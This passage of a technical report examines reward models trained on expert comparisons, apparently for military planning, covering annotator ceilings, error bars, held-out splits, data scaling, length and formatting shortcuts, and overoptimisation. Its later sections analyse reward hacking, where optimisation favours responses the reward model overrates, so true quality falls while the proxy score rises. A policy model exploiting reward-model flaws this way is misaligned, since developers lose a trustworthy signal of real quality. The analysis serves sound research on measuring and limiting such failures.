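| Contractors, Ouyang and colleagues | 72.6% | 84% | 92% right |
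| Physicians, Borgohain and Mariathas | about 78% | 87% | 88% right |
| Legal annotators, *LegalRewardBench* | about 80% | 89% | 87% right |
| Therapists | 87% | 93% | 83% right |

The same measured accuracy looks better when the experts disagree more. Without a measure of how much they agreed on the military plans, a score of 78.4 percent could come from a model that is wrong on one pair in six or on one in seventeen.

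The estimates of agreement are uncertain. *LegalRewardBench* rechecked only 5 percent of its 1,331 pairs, or about 67, so the true agreement could be between 70 and 90 percent, and the ceiling between 82 and 94 percent. *MedSonor* (2026), which presents a medical model that works with clinical audio, had six physicians judge the same 18 comparisons. They agreed 59.6 percent of the time when ties counted as a separate choice, with a 95 percent interval from 46.0 to 73.8. Under the three-option formula, the ceiling is then between 62 and 85 percent.

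### When experts and the reward model err on the same pairs

The 88 percent figure is based on the assumption that the reward model's errors are unrelated to the experts'. But both probably err more often on the same close pairs. Patwardhan and colleagues found that experts agreed most about the work of weaker models, which was easier to tell apart from a human professional's. Borgohain and Mariathas likewise found that physicians agreed on clearly good or bad answers and split on borderline ones. They used the physicians' own marks to decide which answers were borderline, which automatically produces part of this pattern, but a weaker version remained after they corrected for it.

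An extreme case shows why this overstates how often the model picks the better response. Suppose the experts always agree on 56 percent of pairs and choose at random on the other 44 percent. They again agree 78 percent of the time overall. Nobody can predict a random choice, so even a perfect reward model would score only 78 percent. A model that scored 78.4 percent would have to be right on practically every clear pair, but it could be guessing on all the close ones. It would then pick the better response in 78 percent of pairs, whereas the formula gives 88. The formula's estimate is too high because it assumes that every error lowers measured accuracy by the same amount, when errors on the close pairs don't lower it at all.

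The difference is smaller in a milder case. If the experts and the model are each right on 98 percent of the clearer half of the pairs, and the experts are right on 72 percent of the other half, then the same agreement and measured accuracy imply that the model is right on 86 percent of all pairs.

Collecting more votes on each pair can help show whether annotators make independent errors at a constant rate or guess at random on close pairs. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), annotators agreed with each other, and with the researchers, 72 percent of the time. Taking the majority vote of three annotators raised agreement with the researchers to 77 percent. Independent errors at a constant rate would have raised it to about 78 percent, while random guessing on close pairs would have left it at 72 percent, because the majority of three random guesses is still random.

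Another test comes from *TASTE*, in which Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) had panels of five professional designers compare pairs of computer-generated graphics. Three votes per pair would not have been enough for this test, because with two options the pairwise agreement rate determines how often three judges are unanimous. The five designers were unanimous on 17.3 percent of pairs and split three to two on 46.6 percent. With the same overall agreement, a constant error rate predicts 16.5 and 44.9 percent, while the coin-toss case predicts 20.5 and 53.0 percent. The simple formula is closer in both studies, so 88 percent is probably only a modest overestimate. However, these tests concern the judges and don't show where a reward model makes its errors.

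The method used to estimate a ceiling matters as well. Zhu and colleagues put the accuracy of a typical designer at 74.1 percent, but they compare each designer with a majority that includes that designer's own vote. Five people tossing coins would score 69 percent on this measure. They also call any accuracy above 78 percent on their data suspect and suggest that test data has probably leaked into training. That threshold is a sensible warning sign, but a perfect model would match the panel's majority on 83 percent of pairs if the designers' errors are independent. In emotion recognition, the estimates in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) varied so much with the method that the paper claims only a lower bound, that at least about a third of the error on one data set is irreducible.

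Collecting more votes cannot reveal a mistake that all the experts share. If the officers and the reward model both favour longer plans, their agreement counts as accuracy. The "better response" in these formulas is the one that a large panel of similar experts would choose.

### Sampling error

An accuracy measured on a finite set of pairs also varies by chance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting the standard error, which for a share p of n independent pairs is

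standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

The 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way.

| Held-out pairs | Margin around 78.4% | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.1 points | 70.3 to 86.5% |
| 300 | 4.7 points | 73.7 to 83.1% |
| 1,234 | 2.3 points | 76.1 to 80.7% |
| 2,468 | 1.6 points | 76.8 to 80.0% |

The third row would apply if Imanov and colleagues had set aside a tenth of their 12,340 comparisons. Even then, the decimal in 78.4 percent would carry little information. Lv and colleagues report 65.68 percent accuracy for their model, but a test set of a tenth of their 5,651 pairs has a margin of error of 3.9 points.

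These margins are too narrow when pairs come in groups. If a reward model represents a scenario incorrectly, it will probably misrank several pairs of plans for it, so ten pairs from one scenario carry less information than ten from different scenarios. Miller's correction adds up the correlations within each group. For groups of equal size m, where two outcomes in the same group have correlation ρ, it multiplies the standard error by √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). With ten pairs per scenario and a correlation of 0.2, the margin for 1,234 pairs grows from 2.3 to 3.8 points. Outcomes can also be correlated across pairs judged by the same expert. If 47 experts each judged about 26 of those pairs, a correlation of 0.05 would widen the margin from 2.3 to 3.5 points. On one reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the corrected standard error was three times the uncorrected one.

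A developer can compare two reward models more precisely by testing them on the same pairs. With 1,234 independent pairs per model and accuracies near 78 percent, testing on different pairs gives a margin of error of about 3.3 points on the difference, so a three-point gap is not statistically significant. Testing on the same pairs reduces the margin to about 2.3 points if the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, which makes the gap significant.

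### Why whole scenarios and experts should be held out

Splitting the comparisons at random can raise the measured accuracy as well as narrow its apparent margin of error. Ouyang and colleagues asked annotators to rank between four and nine responses to each prompt. Nine responses yield 36 comparisons, and each response appears in eight of them. If a developer set aside a random tenth of the comparisons, almost every response in a held-out pair would also appear in training. The reward model could then score well on the held-out pairs by memorizing which responses usually won in training.

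When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all their comparisons together, the reward model overfitted within a single pass. They solved this by processing all comparisons from a prompt as one unit. They also divided their data by customer so that no customer's prompts appeared in both the training and held-out sets. Lv and colleagues split theirs by query. For military plans, the equivalent is to hold out every plan for a scenario, along with the plans for close variants of that scenario.

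Holding out experts tests whether the reward model has learned a shared standard or the habits of particular people. Ouyang and colleagues divided their annotators into five groups and held out each group in turn, training on the other four. Accuracy fell from 72.4 percent on annotators from the training groups to 69.6 percent on those held out. The drop was small, but the annotators had all taken the same screening test and received the same instructions. Officers from different services or countries might differ more.

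To predict how the model will do with new officers on new scenarios, a developer would need to hold out both at once. If a tenth of the scenarios and a fifth of the experts are set aside, only about 2 percent of the comparisons involve both a new scenario and a new expert. Out of 12,340, that is 247 pairs, which gives a margin of error of at least 5 percentage points. Rotating the held-out groups, as Ouyang and colleagues did, makes better use of a small data set but requires training several reward models.

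### From accuracy to correlation

Accuracy can be hard to picture as a measure of how well scores track quality, and a correlation may be more familiar. The conversion takes two steps. *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* (2024) shows that Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings, equals twice the pairwise accuracy minus one. If scores and quality follow a joint normal distribution, tau also equals (2/π) × arcsin(r), where r is the ordinary correlation. *Bayesian Estimation of Kendall's tau Using a Latent Normal Approach* (2017) traces this relation to Greiner's work of 1909. Together they give

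accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

One can picture reward and quality as two directions separated by an angle whose cosine is their correlation, r. The reward model misranks a pair when the difference between the responses is positive along one direction and negative along the other. The share of pairs it misranks equals the angle divided by 180 degrees, so an error rate of 21.6 percent corresponds to an angle of 39 degrees and a correlation of 0.78. The similarity between 0.78 and 78 percent is a coincidence, since an accuracy of 65 percent gives a correlation of 0.45 and 88 percent gives 0.93.

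A correlation of 0.78 means that the reward accounts for about 61 percent of the variance in the quality the experts perceived. If the reward model is right on 88 percent of pairs after correcting for the experts' errors, its correlation with true quality is 0.93. Both figures depend on the normal distribution and on pairs drawn at random from the responses, but the pairs in many test sets are not drawn that way.

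### Easy pairs and serious errors

Under the same assumptions, a reward model with a correlation of 0.78 ranks 78 percent of random pairs correctly, but it is much more accurate when the gap in quality is wide. It ranks 95 percent of pairs correctly in the third with the widest gaps, and 70 percent in the other two thirds. A developer could therefore report anything from 70 to 95 percent for the same reward model by choosing which pairs to test.

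Accuracy can rise or fall depending on which comparisons the test set includes. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) leaves out comparisons that the human judge called a tie, which removes many of the closest pairs. *Rewarding DINO* (2026), which trains reward models for robots, drops pairs whose true rewards are nearly equal. Lv and colleagues instead kept the two best reports for each query, because the model learns little from an obvious choice. Their 65.68 percent may therefore reflect a harder test more than a worse model. The same may be true of InstructGPT's 72.4 percent compared with the military system's 78.4 percent. Accuracy also depends on which model wrote the responses, and Razin and colleagues warn that a standard benchmark can mislead if its responses differ from those the policy writes in training.

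Accuracy also gives every error the same weight. Suppose two reward models each misrank 216 of 1,000 pairs, so both score 78.4 percent. In each of its errors, the first model prefers a plan that is worse by 0.1 units of quality, for a total loss of 21.6 units. The second makes 206 errors of that size, but in the other ten it prefers a plan that is worse by 10 units, perhaps because the force would run out of fuel. Its total loss is 120.6 units, more than five times as much. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) shows formally that a low rate of pairwise errors does not guarantee a small loss in true reward.

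Some serious errors are hard to spot, so a reward model can miss them. *Rewarding DINO* describes an example from robotics. Two camera images can look almost the same although the robot has just lost its grip on an object in one of them, and the reward model could not identify the exact frame where this happened. A long plan with one wrong fuel figure could be similarly hard to tell from a correct one. Zhu and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy separately for unanimous, majority and narrowly split votes, which at least distinguishes errors on disputed pairs from errors on pairs where every expert saw the difference. Several experts must then judge each pair, so the same number of expert hours covers fewer pairs.

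## How much can a reward model learn from a few thousand comparisons?

Developers can improve a reward model by paying experts for more comparisons, but each extra thousand adds less than the one before. Aouad and colleagues derived a formula for these diminishing returns and tested it in simulations. By their account, the largest improvement in gold reward that a policy can reach grows roughly in proportion to

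√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to fit the reward model and K is the limit on KL divergence from the baseline. The smaller of log M and K is the one that matters. With 12,340 comparisons, log M is 9.4, so letting the policy drift further than 9.4 nats would gain nothing.

### Why the returns diminish

The proof treats the gold rewards of all possible responses as independent draws from one normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random fraction p of the responses suitable as answers, and the policy picks one of those. A baseline that knows nothing about the rewards earns the average, and no policy can beat that average by more than

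σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The limit from K would apply even if every reward were known exactly. Very good responses are rare under the baseline, and making them more common requires diverging from it. A general inequality caps how far any average can move when the probabilities shift by K nats. For a normal distribution, raising the average by one standard deviation requires a divergence of at least half a nat, raising it by two requires at least 2 nats, and raising it by three requires at least 4.5. A divergence of K nats can therefore raise the average by at most √(2K) standard deviations.

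The number of comparisons, M, limits the reward the policy can reach because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. Since the rewards are independent, the labels give no information about any other response, so the expected reward from choosing one of those is no better than average. At best, the policy finds the top response among the about 2pM that experts compared and that suit the prompt. The best of N normal draws is on average at most √(2 log N) standard deviations above the mean. That limit is 3.0 for 100 draws and only 4.3 for 10,000.

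Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can come within a constant factor of this ceiling. With M comparisons, experts would compare every pair among about √(2M) responses (157 responses for 12,340 comparisons), and the policy would choose the highest-ranked response that suits the prompt. If the labels are noisy, ranking responses by their share of wins works almost as well once M is large.

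The independence assumption is strong because it implies that comparing two plans reveals nothing about a third. A reward model is useful only because its training carries over to new responses. Aouad and colleagues tested only on prompts that did not appear in training, so a literal reading of the proof would allow no gain at all. They treat p as a rough stand-in for how well comparisons carry over from one prompt to another. Experiments are needed to show whether real reward models follow the curve that the proof suggests.

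### Testing the formula

Aouad and colleagues used the simulated set-up described earlier, training proxies of three sizes on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They enlarged the training set by adding prompts, with 300 pairs for each, so the smallest set covered two prompts. They then applied best-of-n to 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 responses per prompt, and recorded the highest gold reward at any n. They also reweighted the same responses using the formula for the ideal KL-penalised policy.

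For the smallest proxy with perfect labels, a curve based on √(log M) accounted for 99.2 percent of the variation in peak gold reward (R-squared), compared with 80.3 percent for a curve based on √M and 57.1 percent for a straight line. Across all ten combinations of proxy size, label noise and optimisation method, the √(log M) curve accounted for between 94.7 and 99.2 percent. The lowest values came when about a third of the labels were wrong.

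The evidence for the square root is weaker than the evidence for the logarithm. Plain log M scored 0.990 and √(log M) scored 0.992, but plain log M did slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels. Statistical tests favoured the square root for the two larger proxies with perfect labels. The two curves have nearly the same shape over this range, and ten data points per curve are too few to distinguish them well.

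### From 3,000 to 12,340 comparisons

If the attainable gain is proportional to √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons, raising M from 3,000 to 12,340 increases the gain by about 8 percent, because √(9.42/8.01) is 1.08. Another 8 percent would take about 65,000 comparisons in total. If the gain were proportional to ln M instead, the first increase in M would raise it by 18 percent.

These percentages depend on a proportionality that the experiments didn't establish. The fitted curves have the form a + b√(log M), and a negative intercept a makes the gain at 3,000 comparisons smaller and the step up to 12,340 proportionally larger. A small p, the share of responses that suit a given prompt, has a similar effect. If p is 1 percent, the ceiling in the proof rises by 16 percent over that step rather than 8. Without p, the law also implies, absurdly, that 55 comparisons are enough to make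 full use of a KL budget of 4 nats, since log 55 is about 4. With p at 1 percent, it would take about 2,700.

On both curves, this step accounts for about 23 percent of the total rise between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, a share that does not depend on the intercept. About half of the total rise occurs below 12,340 comparisons, which is only 4 percent of the largest data set. This suggests that a developer with few labels is not hopelessly behind one with many, and that quadrupling the number of labels brings a modest improvement.

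Several features of the experiments limit how far their results apply to expert data. Aouad and colleagues used the gold reward to find the best n for each proxy. A developer can't do that and may stop too early or too late, so the law describes the best case. They didn't test human preferences, and they didn't train a policy, since both of their methods select or reweight responses from an unchanged baseline. On all four prompts they examined, the gold rewards departed from a normal distribution, with a longer tail on the low side. A developer with 12,340 expert comparisons probably wouldn't use 300 on each of 41 scenarios, and the experiments don't show whether more scenarios with fewer pairs each would work better.

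### A small data set that worked

The law describes the effect of changing only the number of comparisons. Careful labelling and a strong base model can matter more than quantity. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) trained a 70-billion-parameter reward model on 6,766 comparisons of answers to general requests. In October 2024 the model ranked first among more than 140 reward models on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 pairs covering chat, safety, mathematics and code.

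Ordinary Bradley-Terry training on these comparisons gave a RewardBench score of 91.5 percent. Giving more weight to pairs with a strong preference raised it to 92.7 percent. The highest score, 94.1 percent, also required separate ratings of each answer's helpfulness.

Training with the reward model also improved a policy, but how much depended heavily on the algorithm. The starting model scored 55.7 on Arena Hard, a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo judges answers to difficult requests. PPO raised this to 58.6, while REINFORCE, a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm, raised it to 85.0 with the same reward model. REINFORCE also made the answers 27 percent longer, but the score also rose from 38.1 to 57.6 on a different benchmark that corrects for length, so length was probably not the main reason for the gain. Both benchmarks used a language model as the judge.

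The figure of 6,766 understates the human effort. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues started with roughly 10,000 pairs and had three to five annotators judge each one, for a total of at least 30,000 judgments. They kept the three most similar judgments per pair, then dropped the 10 percent of pairs on which those three still differed widely and the 22 percent of the remainder that averaged out to a tie. This filtering raised weighted kappa, a measure of agreement between annotators, from 0.489 to 0.878. Part of that rise is automatic, because discarding dissenting votes increases agreement whether or not the dissenters were wrong.

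This care seems to have helped. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues cite earlier results in which 70-billion-parameter reward models trained on the original HelpSteer2 ratings scored above 80 percent on RewardBench's hardest chat questions. Those trained on HH-RLHF, a much larger set that Anthropic released in 2022, scored no more than 60 percent. If a developer collected 12,340 expert judgments and followed the same procedure, with three experts per pair, about 2,900 pairs would remain. Under the bare law, that would lower the attainable gain by 8 percent compared with 12,340 single judgments. Cleaner labels could easily more than make up for that loss, but we can't calculate their effect from the law.

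RewardBench has since lost much of its usefulness. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *HelpSteer3-Preference* that the best models exceed 95 percent and that some questions contain giveaways. In the mathematics section, for example, only the correct answers have the result in a box. Their data set has 40,476 pairs. Annotators needed a relevant degree to judge the science questions and software engineering experience to judge the code. The resulting reward models scored 82.4 percent on RM-Bench and 73.7 percent on JudgeBench, two harder tests, about 10 points better than earlier reward models. The improvement can't be credited to any single change, because the data set was larger and more specialised and the base model was newer.

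Other small data sets have produced much worse results. In *GFRIEND*, Zhao, Bai and Zhao (2025) trained an ordinary 8-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry reward model on 3,000 general comparisons. It scored 61.2 percent on RewardBench, below the 65.0 percent the same language model scored as a judge with no preference training. *RM-Distiller* (2026), which trains small reward models on a larger model's judgments, also reports a sharp decline for ordinary Bradley-Terry training with only 1,000 instructions.

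A reward model trained on 3,000 comparisons can probably score higher than 61.2 percent. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 7,000 comparisons derived from HelpSteer2, and its scores on the four RewardBench categories average 89 percent after a correction for style. Training on about twice as many comparisons should not raise the score by 28 points. The model of Zhao and colleagues also scored below 50 percent on two other tests, worse than guessing, which suggests a problem with the selected pairs or the training settings.

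### What pretraining supplies

A few thousand comparisons can be enough because the base model has already learned much about what a correct proof or a clear explanation looks like from its earlier training. The model that Wang, Bukharin and colleagues started from scored 84.0 percent on RewardBench as a judge before any preference training. Their comparisons mainly taught it how to weigh qualities it could already recognise.

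More pretraining on preferences can partly replace expert labels. Wang, Lin and colleagues collected 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange and labeled them by readers' votes. They trained models on these pairs and then on smaller sets of human preferences. The table gives the 72-billion-parameter model's accuracy, adjusted for length and formatting.

| Test | 7,000 pairs | 7,000 pairs after Stack Exchange | 800,000 pairs |
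|---|---|---|---|
| Correct against incorrect code | 70.5% | 78.8% | 82.3% |
| Correct against incorrect mathematics | 69.9% | 77.2% | 79.4% |
| Sound answers against polished but flawed ones | 83.1% | 89.8% | 87.9% |
| Choices made by users of a chatbot site | 64.8% | 66.7% | 68.1% |

The 7,000 and 800,000 pairs came from different sources, so the columns differ in more than size. Still, on code and mathematics, the Stack Exchange votes closed at least 70 percent of the gap between the small set and the large one. The benefit was smaller for users' choices, where there is no correct answer. During the Stack Exchange training, the models kept improving on tests with right answers but not on tests of people's or AI judges' preferences. Experts use both kinds of judgment when they compare plans, so forum votes might help a reward model spot an arithmetic error but not judge whether the plan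 puts its main effort in the right place.

High scores on general benchmarks may not carry over to a specialist field for the same reason. Zhao and colleagues also tested their 8-billion-parameter language model on pairs of answers to medical questions. Without preference training, it chose the preferred answer 51 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent on RewardBench, so its general knowledge helped very little. Ordinary training on 3,000 medical comparisons raised this to 68 percent. A method that had the model write out its reasoning first reached 83 percent with the same pairs, which suggests that ordinary training left some of the model's knowledge unused.

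Military plans differ even more from benchmark questions. Responses in HelpSteer2 average about 1,500 characters. At 3,000 characters per page, a plan of 20 to 50 pages is 40 to 100 times as long, and its quality may depend on whether page 5 is consistent with page 40. Some training does transfer between fields. A model that Wang, Lin and colleagues trained only on Stack Exchange's mathematics board did almost as well on general preference tests as one trained on the whole site. But that run used 800,000 pairs and showed transfer from a specialist subject to general chat, not the reverse.

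Reward models also inherit unintended preferences from pretraining. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) had reward models score every possible one-word answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Models built on Meta's Llama tended to favour words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", more than models built on Google's Gemma, which favoured words about relationships, such as "love". The underlying language models had the same leanings before any preference training.

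Christian and colleagues then trained Llama and Gemma reward models on identical comparisons. The gap between them narrowed early in training and then levelled off. Closing it took roughly 100,000 comparisons, and reward models built on a third base, Qwen, still differed at that point. The smallest run used 13,000 comparisons, about as many as Imanov and colleagues had. The models were small and answered in single words, and training adjusted only a small set of added weights, so full training might have moved them further. But two developers who trained different base models on the same expert comparisons could well get reward models that match on held-out pairs and disagree on questions the experts never considered.

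### Shortcuts

A reward model can also learn features that often accompany good answers but don't make them good, and length is the best-documented example. Early in training, the model of Wang, Lin and colleagues was right on 82 percent of pairs in which voters had preferred the longer answer, but on only 57 percent of pairs in which they had preferred the shorter one. With more data, accuracy stayed about the same when the longer answer was preferred and rose slowly, in proportion to the logarithm of the number of pairs, when the shorter one was. Each training step used 10,000 pairs, so even at this early stage the model had probably been trained on more comparisons than most expert data sets contain.

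If experts preferred the longer plan in 70 percent of pairs, a reward model with these two accuracies would score 74.5 percent overall. That score would look respectable, although the model would be close to guessing on the remaining 30 percent. Reporting accuracy separately for the two groups takes no extra effort and would reveal this weakness.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examines a data set behind many open reward models. When only one of two answers used a list or similar structure, annotators chose the structured one 65.5 percent of the time, which corresponds to a score advantage of 0.64 in the Bradley-Terry model. A reward model that had learned exactly this tendency would always score the structured answer higher when the two were otherwise equal. A mild preference among annotators can therefore become an absolute one in the reward model,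 even if the model was fitted correctly.

Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model rewrite answers to create pairs that differed mainly in one feature. Four reward models and three general language models acting as judges chose the more structured version 89.5 percent of the time on average. People often liked structure too, so the reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15 percent of those pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed on more than half of the pairs. The answer with more jargon had won only 54.4 percent of the time in the training data, so reward models may learn a shortcut from even a slight imbalance. The researchers tested each feature on just 100 pairs, but the differences are large.

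Politeness seems to have a weaker effect. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) examined a reward model trained on HH-RLHF, a set of 160,800 comparisons of helpful and harmless answers. When a language model changed the tone of a sample of answers but kept their meaning, the reward model's agreement with the human labels fell from 74 to 71 percent. Making a rejected answer sound more positive, or a chosen answer sound less positive, raised the odds of a new error by 12 to 13 percent.

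Such features can improve measured accuracy. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) trained ten models on HH-RLHF. Using the text alone, none scored above 0.74 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When they added four measurements (length, toxicity, similarity to the prompt, and whether the answer was a refusal), the best model reached 0.84. Toxicity and refusals are fair evidence about whether an answer is safe, but none of the four measurements shows whether it is correct.

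### Ambiguous pairs

Many comparisons offer little to learn from. Revel and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo label the answers in HH-RLHF for helpfulness and harmlessness, and its labels showed no difference between the two answers in 73 percent of pairs. Even after training, the reward model they studied ranked 26 percent of its training pairs contrary to the human label. Training corrected many of its earlier errors but also reversed its ranking on 8 percent of pairs that it previously ranked correctly.

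Some of these apparent errors may be mistakes in the labels. Among the pairs GPT-4 Turbo could tell apart, it agreed with the human label 86 percent of the time when the reward model was right both before and after training, but only 34 percent of the time when the reward model was wrong both times. Either the annotators mislabeled many of the pairs in the second group or the two models made the same mistakes, and we can't tell which from the data.

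Ambiguous pairs do more harm in a small data set because chance patterns are less likely to cancel out. Suppose that experts choose effectively at random in 100 near-tied pairs, and that the plans in each pair differ in some irrelevant feature, such as whether the plan opens with a summary. The labels will still favour one side by 60 to 40 or more about 6 percent of the time. Out of 100 irrelevant features, about six would look like real preferences, and a reward model could learn any of them. With 1,000 near-tied pairs for each feature, a split that uneven would almost never happen.

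The filtering in *HelpSteer2-Preference* removes many of these pairs, but it can also remove useful ones. A strong base model can already rank the obvious pairs, so an expert's judgment helps most with the close ones.

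## What happens when a model is optimised against an imperfect reward model?

Optimisation makes high-scoring responses more common. Some responses score high because they are good and others because the reward model overrates them, so overrated responses become more common too. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes this in robotics. The more candidates the system chose from, the more likely the top-scoring one was to be overrated.

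Gold reward therefore tends to rise by less than proxy reward. Sometimes it starts to fall, and a developer can't tell from held-out accuracy whether that will happen.

### Random errors slow the improvement

Suppose that gold reward follows a normal distribution over the baseline's responses, and that the reward model's score is the gold reward plus an independent, normally distributed error. By the conversion given earlier, an accuracy of 78 percent means a correlation of 0.78 between score and gold reward. A response that scores two standard deviations above average has a gold reward 0.78 × 2, or 1.56, standard deviations above average.

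The same rule applies to best-of-n. On average, the highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution lies 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so best-of-16 raises proxy reward by 1.77 standard deviations and gold reward by about 1.38.

| Responses sampled (n) | Gain in proxy reward | Gain in gold reward | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.38 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.96 | 0.55 |
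| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.53 | 0.71 |

The gap widens as n grows, but gold reward never falls, so the errors only waste computation. This reward model needs about 52 samples to reach the gold reward that a perfect one would reach with 16.

Gao and colleagues give a general formula for this case:

gold gain = proxy gain × Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(error))

When the score and quality are measured in the same units, the fraction of a rise in the score that reflects better quality is the square of their correlation, or 0.61. The other 39 percent comes from selecting responses that the reward model overrates. A calibrated reward model has already shrunk its scores to allow for this, so they would rise only as much as quality does. But calibration would not improve the selection itself, and best-of-16 would still gain 1.38 standard deviations of quality, compared with 1.77 for a perfect reward model.

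### A rare, overrated response can make quality fall

A fall requires a different kind of error. In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, Gans (2026) constructs an example with three possible responses to a prompt. The reward is weighted 60 percent on true quality and 40 percent on an irrelevant feature that the third response has a lot of.

| Response | Baseline probability | True quality | Reward |
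|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

C is the worst response and has the highest reward, but the baseline rarely produces it. About 92 percent of pairs of distinct responses drawn from the baseline consist of A and B, and the reward ranks those correctly. It ranks every pair that includes C incorrectly, so its accuracy is about 92 percent. Its correlation with quality is 0.88, and both figures are better than in the previous example.

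The ideal KL-penalised policy weights each response's starting probability by e^(reward/λ), so the penalty weight λ acts as a temperature, and lowering it strengthens the optimisation. At a temperature of 0.05, A's lead of 0.14 over B becomes a factor of e^2.8, or about 16, while C's lead of 0.02 over A becomes a factor of e^0.4, or about 1.5. Probability moves mostly from B to A, and quality improves. At 0.005, C's lead over A becomes a factor of e^4, or about 55, which is enough to overcome C's low starting probability.

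| Temperature | A | B | C | Average reward | Average quality | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 89% | 5% | 5% | 0.613 | 0.857 | 0.47 |
| 0.005 | 31% | 0% | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 | 2.30 |
| Approaching 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 | 3.91 |

As the temperature falls, quality peaks at about 0.862, near a temperature of 0.035, then drops below the baseline's at temperatures under about 0.008. The reward rises throughout, so a developer who watched only the reward would see steady progress.

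The effect of each temperature depends on the scale of the rewards, since multiplying every reward by ten is equivalent to dividing the temperature by ten.

The same flaw affects best-of-n, which picks C whenever C appears among the samples. That is unlikely with four samples and very likely with a hundred. Average quality falls from 0.844 for best-of-4 to 0.762 for best-of-16 and 0.466 for best-of-100. With 19 or more samples, choosing the highest-scoring response gives worse results than taking the first one.

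The two examples differ in the average quality of responses at each score. Best-of-n and the ideal policy both select by score alone, so they move probability towards higher scores without changing the average quality at each score. With normal errors, average quality rises steadily with the score, so more optimisation always helps. In Gans's example, average quality is 0.6 at the lowest score, 0.9 at the middle one and 0.4 at the top, so optimisation helps only until the top score dominates. Held-out accuracy is an average over all test pairs, whereas the result of strong optimisation depends on a few of the highest-scoring responses.

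*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, gold reward has at most one turning point as n grows. That point can be a peak, as in Gans's example, or a trough. Where the conditions hold, a developer who has seen gold reward peak and decline can stop increasing n, because gold reward won't rise again.

### Measuring the rise and fall

The best-known measurements come from Gao and colleagues in 2022, who used the gold-model design described earlier. They kept the policy at 1.2 billion parameters, trained proxies of different sizes on 90,000 comparisons each, and tracked both the gold and proxy rewards as they optimised the policy. Gold reward rose and then fell, while proxy reward kept rising.

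Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the baseline, they found that gold reward, measured from the baseline's average, followed

best-of-n: gold reward = d × (α − β × d)

PPO: gold reward = d × (α − β × log d)

The coefficient α sets how fast gold reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly the rise slows and reverses. According to the formula, gold reward with best-of-n peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to the baseline's level at twice that distance, or four times the divergence in nats. With PPO, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to the baseline's level at about 7.4 times the divergence of the peak. Gold reward therefore declines more gradually with PPO, relative to where it peaks.

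Gao and colleagues chose these formulas to fit the data rather than deriving them from a theory. The PPO formula can't be right very close to the baseline, where its slope is infinite. But they chose the best-of-n formula using up to 1,000 samples per prompt, and it still held when they later ran the experiment with 60,000.

Gao and colleagues attribute the two coefficients to different kinds of error. Random errors like those in the normal example reduce α, because they remove the same share of the gain throughout optimisation. Random errors can't produce a decline, so they attribute β mostly to responses unlike the reward model's training data, for which its scores are unreliable.

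#### Larger reward models and larger policies

Larger reward models led to better policies. For PPO, α was nearly the same at every size, while β shrank smoothly as parameter count grew. A larger reward model therefore did little to speed up the early gains, but it delayed the decline and raised the peak.

The size of the policy mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold reward than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation. Gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence for both, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward, although a larger policy might be expected to exploit the reward model's errors sooner.

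#### Very small data sets

Gao and colleagues also varied the number of comparisons used to train the reward models. Reward models of every size did little better than chance on held-out comparisons when trained on fewer than about 2,000, and optimising against them increased gold reward only slightly. Four passes through the same comparisons produced no more gold reward than one, but a single pass through four times as many comparisons produced much more.

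This finding is a poor guide to what a small set of expert comparisons can do today. The reward models had at most 3 billion parameters and started from GPT-3 models. Gao and colleagues suspected that part of the result was specific to their set-up, because larger models did not need many fewer comparisons than small ones to pass the threshold, which contradicted some of OpenAI's other internal findings. Aouad and colleagues later fitted one smooth curve to runs with as few as 600 comparisons and saw no sign of a threshold. The HelpSteer2 results also show that a strong base model can produce a useful reward model from about 7,000 comparisons. So 2,000 is not a general minimum, though a developer with 1,500 comparisons should still be wary.

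#### The KL penalty

Gao and colleagues ran most of their PPO experiments without a KL penalty. When they added one, the policy reached a higher proxy reward at a given divergence, but not a measurably higher gold reward. The penalty made gold reward level off earlier, much as stopping training early would have. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

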